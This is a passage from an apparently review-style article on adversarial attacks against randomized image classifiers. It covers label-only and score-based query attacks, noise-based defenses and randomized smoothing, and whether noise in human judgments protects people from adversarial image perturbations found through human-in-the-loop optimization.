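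As of late 2026, most randomized defenses that researchers have carefully re-evaluated are much less accurate under white-box attacks than first claimed, although some retain a substantial part of their claimed accuracy. *FlowPure* (2025) proposes a purifier and concludes that none of the methods it tested, including its own, is practically viable against a fully informed attacker. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for another randomized defense, after 100 attack steps that each averaged five gradients. That figure may hold up, but MimicDiffusion's first results were even better, and five samples are few if the gradients vary a lot.

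### Why averaging was cheap

Exact gradients save the most work because one backward pass gives an entry for every color value in the picture. If the average of each entry is a tenth of that entry's standard deviation between draws, as in the earlier example, averaging about 33 gradients gives an estimate with a cosine of 0.5 to the true average gradient, whatever the size of the picture. Random probes would need about 103,000 trials for a color picture of 256 by 256 pixels, even without internal noise.

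Repetition also takes very little time for most classifiers. The original attack on random resizing used up to 30,000 gradients per picture. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense does not become more robust because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Their argument is reasonable when the attacker only has to wait for a computer, but less convincing when every repetition takes up a person's time.

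The attackers also had their own copies of the defenses and knew the distribution of the random draws, so they could practice without querying the real system. Each draw was independent and came from the same distribution. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that randomness hinders an attacker who knows little about the transformations and can make only a few queries. Such an attacker might still work out the transformations and average over them on a private copy, unless the defender keeps changing them. With a human observer, the attacker has no private copy to practice on, and the observer's answers may drift over time.

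## Attacks on noisy classifiers that see only the answers

Like an optimizer working with a person, a query-only attacker has no gradients, and every answer uses up a query. The closest match to the omelet comparison is a label-only attack, in which the attacker gets only hard labels. In other query-only attacks, the attacker also gets scores, which can show whether a small change helped even when the label stays the same.

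### How one wrong label ruins a search

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright designed HopSkipJump (2019), a label-only attack, for classifiers that always give the same answer to the same picture. It starts from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong, such as a photograph of something else, and gradually moves it toward the original while keeping the label wrong. Each round has three steps:

1. The attack looks for the boundary between the right and wrong labels. It queries the midpoint between the current picture and the original, keeps the half of the line that must contain the boundary, and repeats.
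2. It estimates the gradient at the boundary using random probes, adding up the patterns that got the wrong label and subtracting the others.
3. It moves the picture along this estimate, deeper into the wrong class, so that the next boundary search can end closer to the original.

The boundary search is necessary because small patterns tried anywhere else all get the same label.

Suppose the boundary lies 30% of the way from the original to the misclassified picture. The classifier should misclassify the midpoint, so the attack should keep the half nearer the original. If noise flips that one label, the attack keeps the other half, which doesn't contain the boundary. Even if every later answer is correct, the search ends at the midpoint, where the random patterns it tries provide almost no information.

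Such mistakes are likely even when the noise is mild. For small pictures of handwritten digits, HopSkipJump's original settings require about 15 halvings per search. If 5% of labels flip at random, all 15 answers are right only 46% of the time.

### Estimating the noise during the attack

PopSkipJump, an attack by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, keeps the three steps but replaces the halving with a search that allows for wrong answers. It assumes that the chance of getting the right label follows an S-shaped curve along the line between the two pictures. The curve's center, its steepness, and the share of answers that flip at random are unknown, so the attack starts by treating many combinations of these values as equally likely. After each answer, it updates their probabilities using Bayes' rule and queries the point where the next answer should be most informative.

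Locating the boundary more precisely makes the later probes more informative, so the attack needs fewer of them. The search stops when ten more queries would save fewer than ten probes. PopSkipJump then puts its estimate of the curve into the sample-size formula for random probes to calculate how many it needs to match the accuracy HopSkipJump would have without noise.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared the attacks on a handwritten-digit classifier whose labels they flipped at random. The table gives the median size of the change to the picture, adjusted for the number of pixels, with the median number of queries in brackets. Smaller changes mean a better attack.

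| Labels flipped | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three answers | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 (12,844) | 0.005 (38,532) | 0.006 (14,270) |
| 5% | 0.022 (13,333) | 0.007 (42,009) | 0.006 (17,856) |
| 10% | 0.036 (13,108) | 0.013 (40,813) | 0.006 (17,931) |

With 5% of answers flipped, HopSkipJump's changes were almost four times as large as without noise. The changes made by the boundary attack, an older label-only method, were more than thirty times as large. PopSkipJump's changes stayed about the same size, but it needed 25% more queries. Raising the flip rate to 10% added almost no queries, probably because the implementation distinguished only two levels of this kind of noise.

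Flipping 5% or 10% of labels is mild compared with the noise in close human judgments. If every answer flips with probability ν, an attack needs 1/(1 − 2ν)² times as many probes. The factor is 1.2 at 5%, 25 at 40% and 625 at 48%. An otherwise perfect observer whose answers flip 48% of the time is right on 52% of trials, like the participants in the cat comparison of Veerabadran and colleagues. Treating people as such an observer is only a rough approximation, because their mistakes depend on how similar the pictures are.

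The number of queries PopSkipJump needed also rose steeply in the experiments with stronger noise, and could reach a million per picture. For the digits, a graphics processor took about a minute to run that many. A person answering every three seconds would need over 800 hours.

Most of these queries go into estimating gradients, which takes at least 100 times as many queries as finding the boundary. Wrong labels do the most damage in the boundary search, but correcting for them there takes few extra queries.

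When HopSkipJump repeated every query and took a majority vote, it needed several orders of magnitude more queries than PopSkipJump to match its results, even when the noise was low. Much of the difference was due to HopSkipJump's tiny probes. Voting did far better with probes as large as PopSkipJump's, but it still needed many more queries.

The exact number of probes per round may not matter much. On a noiseless classifier, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used up to five times HopSkipJump's usual number. Each round made more progress, but the attack got about as far with the same total number of queries.

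They also tested PopSkipJump on classifiers that randomly switch off neurons, add noise to the picture, or crop and resize it. After the same number of rounds, the changes it made to the picture were about as small as HopSkipJump's on the undefended networks, whatever the type or strength of the randomness. They concluded that these defenses "offer almost no extra robustness" to label-only attacks.

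That conclusion is about the size of the change, with no limit on the number of queries. For each attack, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used full access to the network to find the point where the right and wrong classes were equally likely, and measured the distance to it. An attack therefore did well if it found a direction in which a small change made the two classes equally likely.

### Adding noise to every query

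In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) tested a defense that adds fresh Gaussian noise to the picture at every query. They measured how many attacks fail within a limited number of queries, usually 10,000. They focused on attacks that use scores, such as NES (natural evolution strategies), which estimates a gradient from how the score changes after random probes.

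The effect of the defense depends on how large its noise is compared with the attacker's probes. Let ν now be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, and μ that of the probe. The attack compares the score with and without the probe, so the difference contains noise from two queries. If the score changes linearly, the noise ratio is

r = √2 · ν/μ,

and the number of probes needed grows as 1 + r². With ν = 0.02 (about 5 levels out of 255) and μ = 0.001, r is 28, and the attacker needs about 800 times as many probes as without the defense. Probes ten times as large would reduce the factor to 9. Qin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of queries that also grows roughly as the square of ν/μ when the ratio is large.

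In the CIFAR-10 experiments, NES almost never failed when the noise level ν and the probe size μ were both 0.01. But the attacker can't keep enlarging the probes, because the score does not change linearly over long distances. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%. The defender can't keep adding noise either, because it makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures. At ν = 0.02, one network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.6% to 93.6%.

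Attackers who know about the noise can also repeat each query and average the scores, as in EOT. Qin and colleagues tested this with ν = 0.02 and, for NES, μ = 0.001. With ten repeats and ten times the query budget, NES's failure rate fell from 48.4% to 34.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.2% to 69.1% on ImageNet. They concluded that averaging has a limited effect. They also proved an upper bound on the attacker's error, part of which remains even with infinitely many repeats. But Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, object that this is only an upper bound, and that proving the defense works would require a lower bound.

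The small probes also made the defense look stronger. When Qin and colleagues used the same amount of noise but tuned the probe size and number of repeats in the attacker's favor, NES failed on only 5% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 24.5% of ImageNet pictures, although the networks may have been different.

### Which attacks benefit from repeating queries

An attacker with a fixed budget of 10,000 queries who repeats each one ten times can try only 1,000 different pictures. Whether the repeats are worthwhile depends on the attack. The table shows the share of pictures that survived 10,000 queries, first without repeats and then with ten. The results for noise added to the picture come from Qin and colleagues. The results for noise added inside the network come from similar tests by Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based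 Adversarial Attacks*.

| Attack | Noise in the picture, CIFAR-10 | Noise in the picture, ImageNet | Noise inside the network, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 30.1% → 12.1% | 35.3% → 17.1% | 58.4% → 23.1% |
| SignHunter | 36.7% → 19.1% | 53.2% → 43.1% | 42.4% → 17.0% |
| NES | 48.4% → 44.3% | 76.2% → 78.1% | 77.9% → 86.0% |

Square and SignHunter are accept-or-reject searches. Square, for example, changes a randomly placed square of the picture and keeps the change if the score moves toward a wrong answer. Repeating queries made both attacks much more successful, but made NES only slightly more successful in one test and less successful in the other two.

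Accept-or-reject searches have trouble with noise when most of the changes they try are harmful. Suppose one change in ten helps, each of the others does as much harm as a helpful one does good, and the attack judges each change correctly 69% of the time. Out of a hundred changes, it accepts about 7 helpful and 28 harmful ones, so the picture moves in the wrong direction, and trying more changes without repeating queries would move it further that way. If averaging ten answers per change raises the reliability to 94%, the attack accepts about 9 helpful changes and 5 harmful ones, and makes progress.

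NES can use harmful probes by subtracting any pattern that moves the score the wrong way, which helps as much as adding a good one. The omelet procedure can also use either answer because it compares two opposite changes. NES combines many probes before each step, so much of the noise already averages out. As with the omelet, new probes usually reduce the error more than repeats do. Ten repeats also leave NES with a tenth as many steps, which Qin and colleagues suggest is why it did worse on ImageNet.

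Noise can also disrupt a search that keeps track of its best score. If noise makes one score unusually good, later pictures may not beat it even if they are better. Averaging makes such scores rarer.

Some attacks do not fit this pattern. ECO, another accept-or-reject search, failed more often with ten repeats in Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test (79.3% instead of 72.0%). Bandit, which estimates gradients but also reuses information from earlier steps, failed less often (54.3% instead of 69.6%).

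### Noise inside the network

The noise ratio also determines how well the defense of Nguyen and colleagues works. They show that the chance of a wrong accept-or-reject decision depends on the ratio through an arctangent, as does the accuracy of a person with induced noise. As the ratio grows, this chance levels off near one half, the same as a coin flip. Here the ratio also depends on how strongly the score responds to changes in the hidden layer compared with changes in the picture. In their measurements, this relative sensitivity increased after a step toward an adversarial example, so an attack may face more effective noise as it progresses.

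Noise in deeper layers can give more protection than noise in the picture for the same loss of ordinary accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues tested both on a CIFAR-10 network, at noise levels that gave an ordinary accuracy of 94.9% in each case. After 10,000 queries by the Square attack, the network still classified 58.4% of pictures correctly with noise in its hidden layers and 27.1% with noise in the picture. When the attack repeated each query ten times within the same total number of queries, these figures fell to 23.1% and 3.2%. For another network, the figures with repeats were closer, at 21.1% and 13.3%.

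They also tested label-only attacks. Against one of these, SignFlip, the first network's accuracy rose from 6.4% without a defense to 86.0% with noise in the picture and 76.5% with noise in the hidden layers. The noise lowered ordinary accuracy by about 3 points. SignFlip, like HopSkipJump, relies on each label being correct, so these results may be due more to the attack's weakness than to the strength of the defenses.

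### Defenses from 2026

Three defenses from 2026 change the scores but not the label, so they do not reduce ordinary accuracy. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies a network's raw class scores by a random factor at every query, which keeps the classes in the same order but changes how confident the network appears.

They tested the defense on CIFAR-10 against the Square attack, which could take up to 1,000 steps regardless of how many times it repeated each query. Repeating each query ten times raised the attack's success rate from 36% to only 43% with random factors from 0.5 to 1,000, compared with 57% to 83% with noise in the picture (ν = 0.01) and 59% to 72% with noise inside the network.

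Averaging probably helps so little because most of the random factors are huge. About 99% of them exceed 10, which usually brings the network's confidence in the top class close to 100%, so small changes to the picture have almost no visible effect. In about 90% of sets of ten repeats, every factor exceeds 10. Dashtbani and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough repeats could still remove the effect of the randomness. In examples with 100 repeats, the averaged scores closely followed the true ones.

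The main version of Fu and colleagues' defense distorts the reported gap between the two highest scores without using randomness. A change that brings the picture closer to a wrong label sometimes makes the gap look larger and sometimes smaller. They tested the defense against four versions of the Square attack, each limited to 2,500 queries. Two versions occasionally accepted changes that appeared to hurt the attack, and another switched between reducing and increasing the reported gap whenever it got stuck.

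Against the most successful version of the attack, one ImageNet network kept 61% accuracy with their defense and 46% or 53% with noise added to the picture, depending on the noise level. None of the four versions averaged repeated answers, so the test probably overstates how well the noise would protect against an attacker who did. An earlier defense that distorts scores in a fixed pattern kept 73% accuracy under the standard attack but 22% under the switching version, so a fixed distortion can fail badly once the attacker adapts to it.

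*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) also argues against relying on random noise, because a determined attacker can average it out or use more queries. Its defense changes the scores so that the attacker's estimated gradient points as far from the true one as a limit on the distortion allows. The error is the same at every query, so repetition cannot remove it.

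These defenses depend on a difference between the scores they report and the label that determines whether an attack succeeds. A label-only attack ignores the scores, so the defense doesn't affect it. Dashtbani and colleagues reply that label-only attacks often need thousands of queries, while the best attacks that use scores need only dozens. With a person's choices, the observed response can't be separated in this way from what the optimizer is trying to change. If someone consistently prefers one omelet for an odd reason, that preference is part of the response probability that the optimizer is trying to shift.

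### Small changes or few queries

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that randomness adds almost no robustness, while Qin and colleagues found that it stops many attacks. These findings are compatible because the first group measured how small a change the attacker can eventually find, and the second measured how often an attacker succeeds before running out of queries. PopSkipJump used over 14,000 queries on the digits even without noise, so a limit of 10,000 would have stopped it before it finished on any of the classifiers in the table.

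A query limit is realistic in some settings. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, argue that averaging is a poor way to overcome randomness because these attacks aim to save queries. Nguyen and colleagues add that many similar queries may arouse suspicion. Gu and colleagues also claim that averaged gradients remain wrong because networks are highly nonlinear. This claim is less convincing, because an attacker who wants to change a random classifier's typical answer needs the gradient of its average response, which averaging can estimate.

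Noise can still help against attackers who adapt to it, if their number of queries is limited. Qin and colleagues added noise to a network trained on adversarial examples and tuned the attacks' probe sizes and the number of times each probe was repeated. The noise raised the Square attack's failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 49.9% to 73.0% and lowered accuracy on unattacked images by about 2 points.

However, the protection weakens as the query budget grows. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests with noise added to the image, the Square attack with five repeats of each query reduced one network's accuracy to 24.2% after 1,000 queries and 10.5% after 5,000. More efficient attacks might reduce accuracy further. The averaging attacks repeated every query equally often, whereas PopSkipJump adjusts the number of queries to the noise and needed far fewer than voting did.

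## Optimization with people in the loop

Psychologists used noisy answers to guide searches long before anyone attacked a neural network. The simplest of these searches have one dimension, such as contrast. To measure a contrast threshold, an experimenter has to show stripes with contrasts near it, because people almost always detect much stronger stripes and can only guess about much fainter ones. The threshold is unknown at the start, so adaptive methods choose each contrast based on the earlier answers.

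A staircase does this with a fixed rule. In a common version, the stripes become one step fainter after two correct answers in a row and one step stronger after any wrong answer. The contrast settles where both moves are equally likely. If p is the chance of a correct answer, then p² = ½ at that point, so p is about 71%. A lucky guess can make the next stripes too faint, but the person then makes more mistakes and the contrast rises again. This lets a staircase recover from errors that would make a binary search fail. A staircase usually takes several dozen trials.

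QUEST, which Watson and Pelli published in 1983, uses all the earlier answers to choose each contrast. It starts with a probability for every possible threshold. After each answer, it multiplies each probability by the chance of getting that answer if that threshold were correct, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose thresholds of 2%, 3% and 4% are equally likely, and people with those thresholds would answer correctly 99%, 82% and 65% of the time when shown stripes of 3% contrast. A wrong answer at that contrast changes the three probabilities to 2%, 33% and 65%. A correct answer changes them less, to 40%, 33% and 26%, because it might have been a guess.

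A typical QUEST run lasts about 40 trials. If the person's accuracy rises with contrast as steeply as QUEST usually assumes, 40 ideally placed trials estimate the threshold with a standard error of about 8%. PopSkipJump uses the same principle to search for the boundary between two labels.

Noise does little harm here because the experimenter knows in advance that more contrast helps, whereas the optimizer has no such information about which change makes the omelet more cat-like.

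### Sampling from the noise

Markov chain Monte Carlo is a statistical method that samples from complicated distributions by proposing random moves and accepting or rejecting each according to a probability rule. In Markov chain Monte Carlo with People (MCMCP), which Sanborn and Griffiths introduced in 2007, a person's choices replace that rule.

Peterson, Suchow and colleagues (2018), in *Capturing human category representations by sampling in deep feature spaces*, combined MCMCP with a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. The program randomly changes the numbers behind the current picture and shows the old and new pictures side by side. A person picks the better example of a category, such as "bird", and the chosen picture becomes the current one. The method assumes that

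P(the person picks the new picture) = v(new) / (v(new) + v(current)),

where v measures how well a picture represents the category. In the long run, the chain then visits each picture in proportion to its v. If one picture wins three out of four comparisons with another, the chain visits it three times as often. Response noise is part of this sampling process, so the experimenter does not have to remove it.

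The original justification for the formula was posterior probability matching, which does not fit the behavior of practiced observers in hard detection tasks. But *Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues, 2020) showed that the formula also holds if people always pick the option that seems better at that moment, as long as the noise in their impressions has a certain distribution. The chain spends more time near the best pictures when there is less noise.

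Peterson and colleagues first collected about 3,200 choices from 50 people for four categories of faces, then 41,600 choices from 650 people for ten categories, such as birds and fire hydrants. Each person made 64 choices in about five minutes, continuing chains that earlier participants had started.

Peterson and colleagues compared MCMCP with classification images, a random-probe method that averages the patterns people choose. Other people consistently preferred MCMCP's average faces, even when the random probes had used twice as many choices. Peterson and colleagues also used the averages for ten categories, split into two groups of five, to classify real photographs. MCMCP's averages gave 37% and 42% correct in the two groups, compared with 30% and 26% for the random probes and 20% for chance. Adapting the pictures to earlier answers helped, although the results were still rough after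 about 4,000 choices per category.

*PriorProbe* (2026) applies the method to faces described by 16 numbers. A network proposes only faces likely to show the target emotion, so people spend fewer trials on poor candidates.

MCMCP would work badly if each step changed the picture only slightly. If people prefer the better of two pictures 52% of the time, the chain visits it only 8% more often than the other, and the samples are almost as random as the proposals. Peterson and colleagues avoided searching pixel by pixel because random pixel noise rarely changes a picture meaningfully.

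Harrison and colleagues replaced the two pictures with a slider. In Gibbs Sampling with People, a participant adjusts one dimension with the slider until, for example, a face looks as trustworthy as possible, and the next step moves to another dimension. A slider can provide much more information than a choice between two options. *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (2020) likewise argues that searching a continuous range takes far fewer rounds than comparing pairs.

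| What people adjusted | Dimensions | Steps per chain | Answers per step | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical chords | 2 | 40 | 1 | Different people |
| Colors | 3 | 30 | 1 or 10 | Different people |
| Emotion in speech | 7 | 21 | 1 | One person |
| Faces | 10 | 50 | 5 | Different people |

In the color experiment, people looked for colors that matched words such as "lavender". New participants rated the colors found with the slider higher than those found with MCMCP, and averaging ten answers per step raised the ratings further. Averaging reduces the noise, which makes the sampler more like an optimizer. Harrison and colleagues still want to keep some noise because it helps the search explore.

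The searches needed few answers. For faces, one pass through the ten dimensions, or 50 answers per chain, was enough to capture traits such as "serious" or "youthful". For speech, the ratings leveled off after one pass through seven dimensions, or seven answers from a single person. Response noise evidently doesn't prevent optimization when there are few dimensions and each has a large effect.

### Modeling the noise

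Bayesian optimization extends the idea behind QUEST to several dimensions. It models how good every possible option is, uses the model to choose what to show next, and updates the model after each answer. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) adapted this method to comparisons by modeling each option's probability of winning. It used a Gaussian process, which typically assumes that similar options have similar values. An answer about one picture therefore gives some evidence about similar pictures too, so the optimizer can average out noise without repeating a question.

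*Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for people who have a picture in mind but can't get an image generator to produce it from a description. The user repeatedly picks the variant closest to that picture from several options. The simplest model of a choice between two variants is the forced-choice formula from signal detection theory, applied to how much the user likes each one.

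Rajagopalan and colleagues expect to ask a user only about 50 questions. To work within this limit, they offer more than two variants at a time and search a small set of distortions inside the generator instead of individual pixels. When thirty volunteers compared the final images with the targets, the method did better than five others.

Budgets like this limit the number of dimensions. In simulations with noisy comparisons, *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) mostly uses 2 + 10d evaluations for d dimensions, with about one comparison per evaluation. By this rule, a 32 by 32 grayscale picture, with one dimension per pixel, would take more than 10,000 comparisons. The data scientists in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) took 7.8 to 12.7 seconds on average to compare two sets of results. At that speed, the picture would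 take 22 to 36 hours, and even that many comparisons might not be enough if the options were as similar as two omelets. *Optimizing Algorithms From Pairwise User Preferences* (2023) warns that Bayesian optimization can struggle with many dimensions and very few queries.

### People as judges of similarity

Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, used human answers to create adversarial examples that fooled a network rather than people. They used CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that generates a batch of altered pictures, keeps the best few, and generates the next batch around them. The program blacked out any picture that the network still classified correctly. From the rest, a person picked those that looked most like the original.

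In one version, the person picked two of four pictures in each of 180 rounds, and the search altered individual pixels. In another, the person picked five of 20 pictures in each of three rounds, and the search only darkened the red, green and blue channels by different amounts.

Response noise could do little damage in this experiment because whether a picture counted as misclassified depended only on the network's output, which was always the same for a given picture. An observer's careless choice could make the final picture look less like the original, but could not make the attack fail.

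People also largely agreed about similarity. When 20 people each picked five pictures from sets of up to 20, their choices differed from the group average by 0.73 picks, whereas random choices from 20 pictures would have differed by almost four. Salamati and colleagues left open whether their method could produce examples that fool people too.

### Pooling answers from many people

Most of the searches with real participants combined answers from many people. In *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases* (2022), for example, people chose the color of one tile in a 16-tile grid, and each step of the chain went to a new participant. Pooling lets an optimizer collect far more answers than one person could give.

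Averaging answers from different people also reduces slow noise, which more answers from the same session cannot do. In the earlier example, with independent noise of 1 and slow noise of 0.5, averaging 100 answers from one session left noise of about 0.5. Averaging one answer from each of 100 people would leave 0.11.

However, with pooling, the search optimizes the average response of a population, and differences between people add noise on top of the variation within each person's responses. The model of Harrison and colleagues uses a single noise term for both.

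These differences may matter little for a single pair of pictures. Suppose d′ for the altered picture averages 0.3 across people, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The crowd would pick it on 57.9% of trials, compared with 58.4% if everyone had a d′ of 0.3.

Differences between people matter more when the optimizer has to find a direction. Suppose everyone's gradient has the same length, and any two people's gradients have a cosine of 0.25. The average gradient is half as long as an individual one, so estimating its direction with random probes takes four times as many trials. The average has a cosine of 0.5 with each person's gradient, so a small step along it affects each person half as much as an equal step along their own gradient. Averaging mostly cancels out weaknesses that only a few people have. It is unclear how similar people's gradients are for small changes to a photograph.

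Pooling also works best when people answer independently. In a talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein showed the audience two nearly identical pictures and asked which looked more like a cat. By his estimate, about 50% more hands went up for the altered picture, far more than the bias of 2 to 3 points he reported from the experiments. The pair may have been unusually effective, but the audience could also see how others were voting.

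### Testing finished images on people

Researchers who wanted to change how people classify pictures have mostly avoided searches that rely on noisy human responses. They optimized the pictures on neural networks, which provide exact gradients, and then tested the finished pictures on people. The number of trials this test needs depends on the size of the effect, not on the number of pixels or optimization steps.

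Elsayed and colleagues optimized each picture against ten networks at once, because patterns that fool many networks are more likely to fool another. They allowed changes of 32 levels out of 255. They also tested the same pattern upside down, to check that the pictures weren't just harder to see. The 38 participants made more errors with the real patterns, and Veerabadran and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the increase.

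Some of these errors may have occurred because the pattern hid important parts of the object. But Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures that belonged to neither of the two classes people could choose from, such as an airplane when the choices were "cat" and "dog". People chose the class the pattern targeted more often than they would by chance, which hiding parts of the object would not explain.

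Later, Veerabadran and colleagues tested 50 people with unlimited viewing time. The participants made errors on 13.5% of the altered cat and dog images and 8.9% of the controls.

In the omelet experiment, each of the 389 participants made 96 judgments, plus eight easy ones to check that they were paying attention. If the judgments were split equally among the four sizes of change, the 52% figure for the smallest size comes from about 9,300 judgments and has a standard error of half a percentage point. Averaged over all four sizes, the largest being 16 levels, people picked the targeted picture on 55% to 57% of trials.

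It is harder to tell which individual pictures worked. Each of the 1,536 pairs received about 24 judgments, which gives a standard error of 10 points. An optimizer would need much more precise results to choose between them.

The effects are much larger when the networks have been trained on adversarial examples and the changes to the images are bigger. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used such networks to alter photographs. They showed the photographs for a fifth of a second to 119 people, who chose among nine kinds of animal in sessions of 100 main trials. About 90% of the time, people no longer chose the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular new category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Longer viewing times, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

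Gaziv and colleagues limited the overall size of the change, not the change to each pixel. If the change were spread evenly, their limit would allow about 20 levels per color value, ten times the smallest changes in the omelet experiment. So the result doesn't refute the crocodile conjecture, which concerns changes of at most 1% per pixel, but it does show that effective changes exist at this larger size. If a search guided only by human answers failed to find one at that size, a lack of such changes would not be a good explanation.

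Large effects are also easy to measure. If ten people were guessing, six or more would choose the same predetermined category less than 0.03% of the time.

These methods can find only changes that affect both networks and people, and the overlap is limited. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reports weak agreement between people and networks on adversarial images, with large differences between participants and between images. Agreement fell to near chance when the experiments controlled for cues such as color and for the answer options.

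In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues reported a stricter test in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used CMA-ES to adjust 130 inputs to an image generator until two networks, both trained on adversarial examples, confidently disagreed about the picture. Each search could try up to 11,000 pictures, so the main set of 2,688 searches could have tried almost 30 million. The 60 participants judged only the 1,008 finished pictures that the researchers selected. Each picture received ten judgments, for a total of 10,080.

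The networks predicted people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of trials, which is about chance. Response noise can't explain this, because the majority of the other participants predicted the same choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. When the search had targeted two other networks instead, a network matched people on 65% to 72% of trials. This suggests that each network has its own weaknesses, which a search finds only by targeting that network.

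### The search that nobody has published

As of December 2026, no published search appears to have produced a small adversarial perturbation from human responses alone. The successful searches with people made large changes to a few influential dimensions, while the studies with small perturbations used networks to determine the perturbation directions.

The number of trials required is an obvious reason. At the noise level of the omelet comparison, one rough gradient estimate for a 256 by 256 pixel color image would take about 17.5 million trials. At 104 trials per person, as in that experiment, this would require about 168,000 people.

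There also does not seem to be a published attempt that failed, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that people are robust. Reznik and colleagues mention Kriegeskorte's suggestion that individual people may have their own adversarial weaknesses, which stay hidden because a single observer is so hard to target. Optimizing on networks would probably miss such weaknesses, and pooling answers would average most of them out.

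## Whether noise makes an observer robust or only slower to attack

If people do have hidden adversarial weaknesses, response noise might only hide them, so that anyone who collected enough answers would find them. It might instead shrink them, so that a pattern that would fool a noiseless version of a person would barely change the real person's response probability. Collecting more answers would then only confirm that the effect is small.

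Suppose two noiseless classifiers label a picture "omelet", and an attacker moves the picture step by step in one direction. The first classifier's label changes to "cat" at a distance of 1 and stays there. The second's is "cat" only between 1.0 and 1.1. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to the picture's position, the first classifier still answers "cat" more often than not beyond a distance of 1, so noise only makes the boundary harder to find. For the second, even a picture in the middle of the narrow band stays inside it only 8% of the time, so the most common answer is "omelet" at every distance and no longer has the weakness.

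Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, warn against confusing these two cases when a defense has obfuscated gradients.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing shrinks weaknesses on purpose. It adds fresh Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change the vote can withstand. With two classes, no change shorter than

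R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each color value, p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into standard deviations. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared color-value changes, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. If σ is 0.5 and 99% of copies get the label "omelet", R is 1.16.

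The proof starts from the fact that changing the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The attacker wants as many copies as possible to cross into the wrong class. Among all classifiers that give the original picture the same p, the most vulnerable one has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the winning label's share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. The share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. Every other classifier does at least as well, so the guarantee holds for any network.

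On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee the correct answer for 49% of pictures against changes of length 0.5, and for 12% against changes of length 3. The noise reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures to 67% and 44%, respectively. A change of length 3, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel color picture, alters each color value by about 2 levels out of 255, the same as the smallest change in the omelet experiment.

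Smoothing doesn't always help, though. Cohen and colleagues show that a classifier with a flat boundary gives the same answers after smoothing as before. The signal detection calculations for the omelet assume that cat-likeness changes linearly with small changes to the picture. Under that assumption, noise makes the effect of a small change harder to detect but does not remove it.

The effect of noise also depends on where it enters. If a person first judges how cat-like a picture is and symmetrical noise then disturbs that judgment, their more common answer is the same as it would be without noise. Only noise that enters before some nonlinear step can remove a narrow weakness. Human vision has both kinds of noise, and the randomness of light is an example of the early kind.

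Early noise would have to be very strong to guarantee much robustness. Suppose it is equivalent to independent noise of 1.5% of the brightness range in every color value of a 256 by 256 picture, and that a person calls the picture an omelet 99% of the time. The formula then guarantees only that changes of up to about 0.02 levels per color value won't alter the person's usual answer. That is a hundredth of the smallest change in the omelet experiment. The person may be far more robust than that, but the theorem would not explain the additional robustness.

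### Freezing the randomness

Removing a classifier's randomness is one way to test whether that randomness protects it. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) made three defenses reuse the same random numbers for every query, then ran the attacks from the original evaluations on CIFAR-10 images.

Randomized smoothing was about equally robust with frozen and fresh noise once it used at least five noisy copies, far fewer than the usual 100. A defense based on an energy model, which adds noise to a picture and then nudges it toward pictures that score as typical under the model, also behaved almost identically with either kind of noise. DiffPure lost more, with 67% accuracy using a single noise pattern compared with 88% using fresh noise. Its accuracy was 83% when it alternated between two patterns, and with three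 it matched the fresh-noise version.

Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the deterministic parts of the defenses, such as DiffPure's denoising and the vote in randomized smoothing. The noise's unpredictability adds little. Noise still matters in smoothing, because a vote over five noisy copies of a picture averages the network's answers over nearby pictures even when the noise is frozen. But freezing the noise removes the formal guarantee, because an attacker who knows the patterns can fit a change to them.

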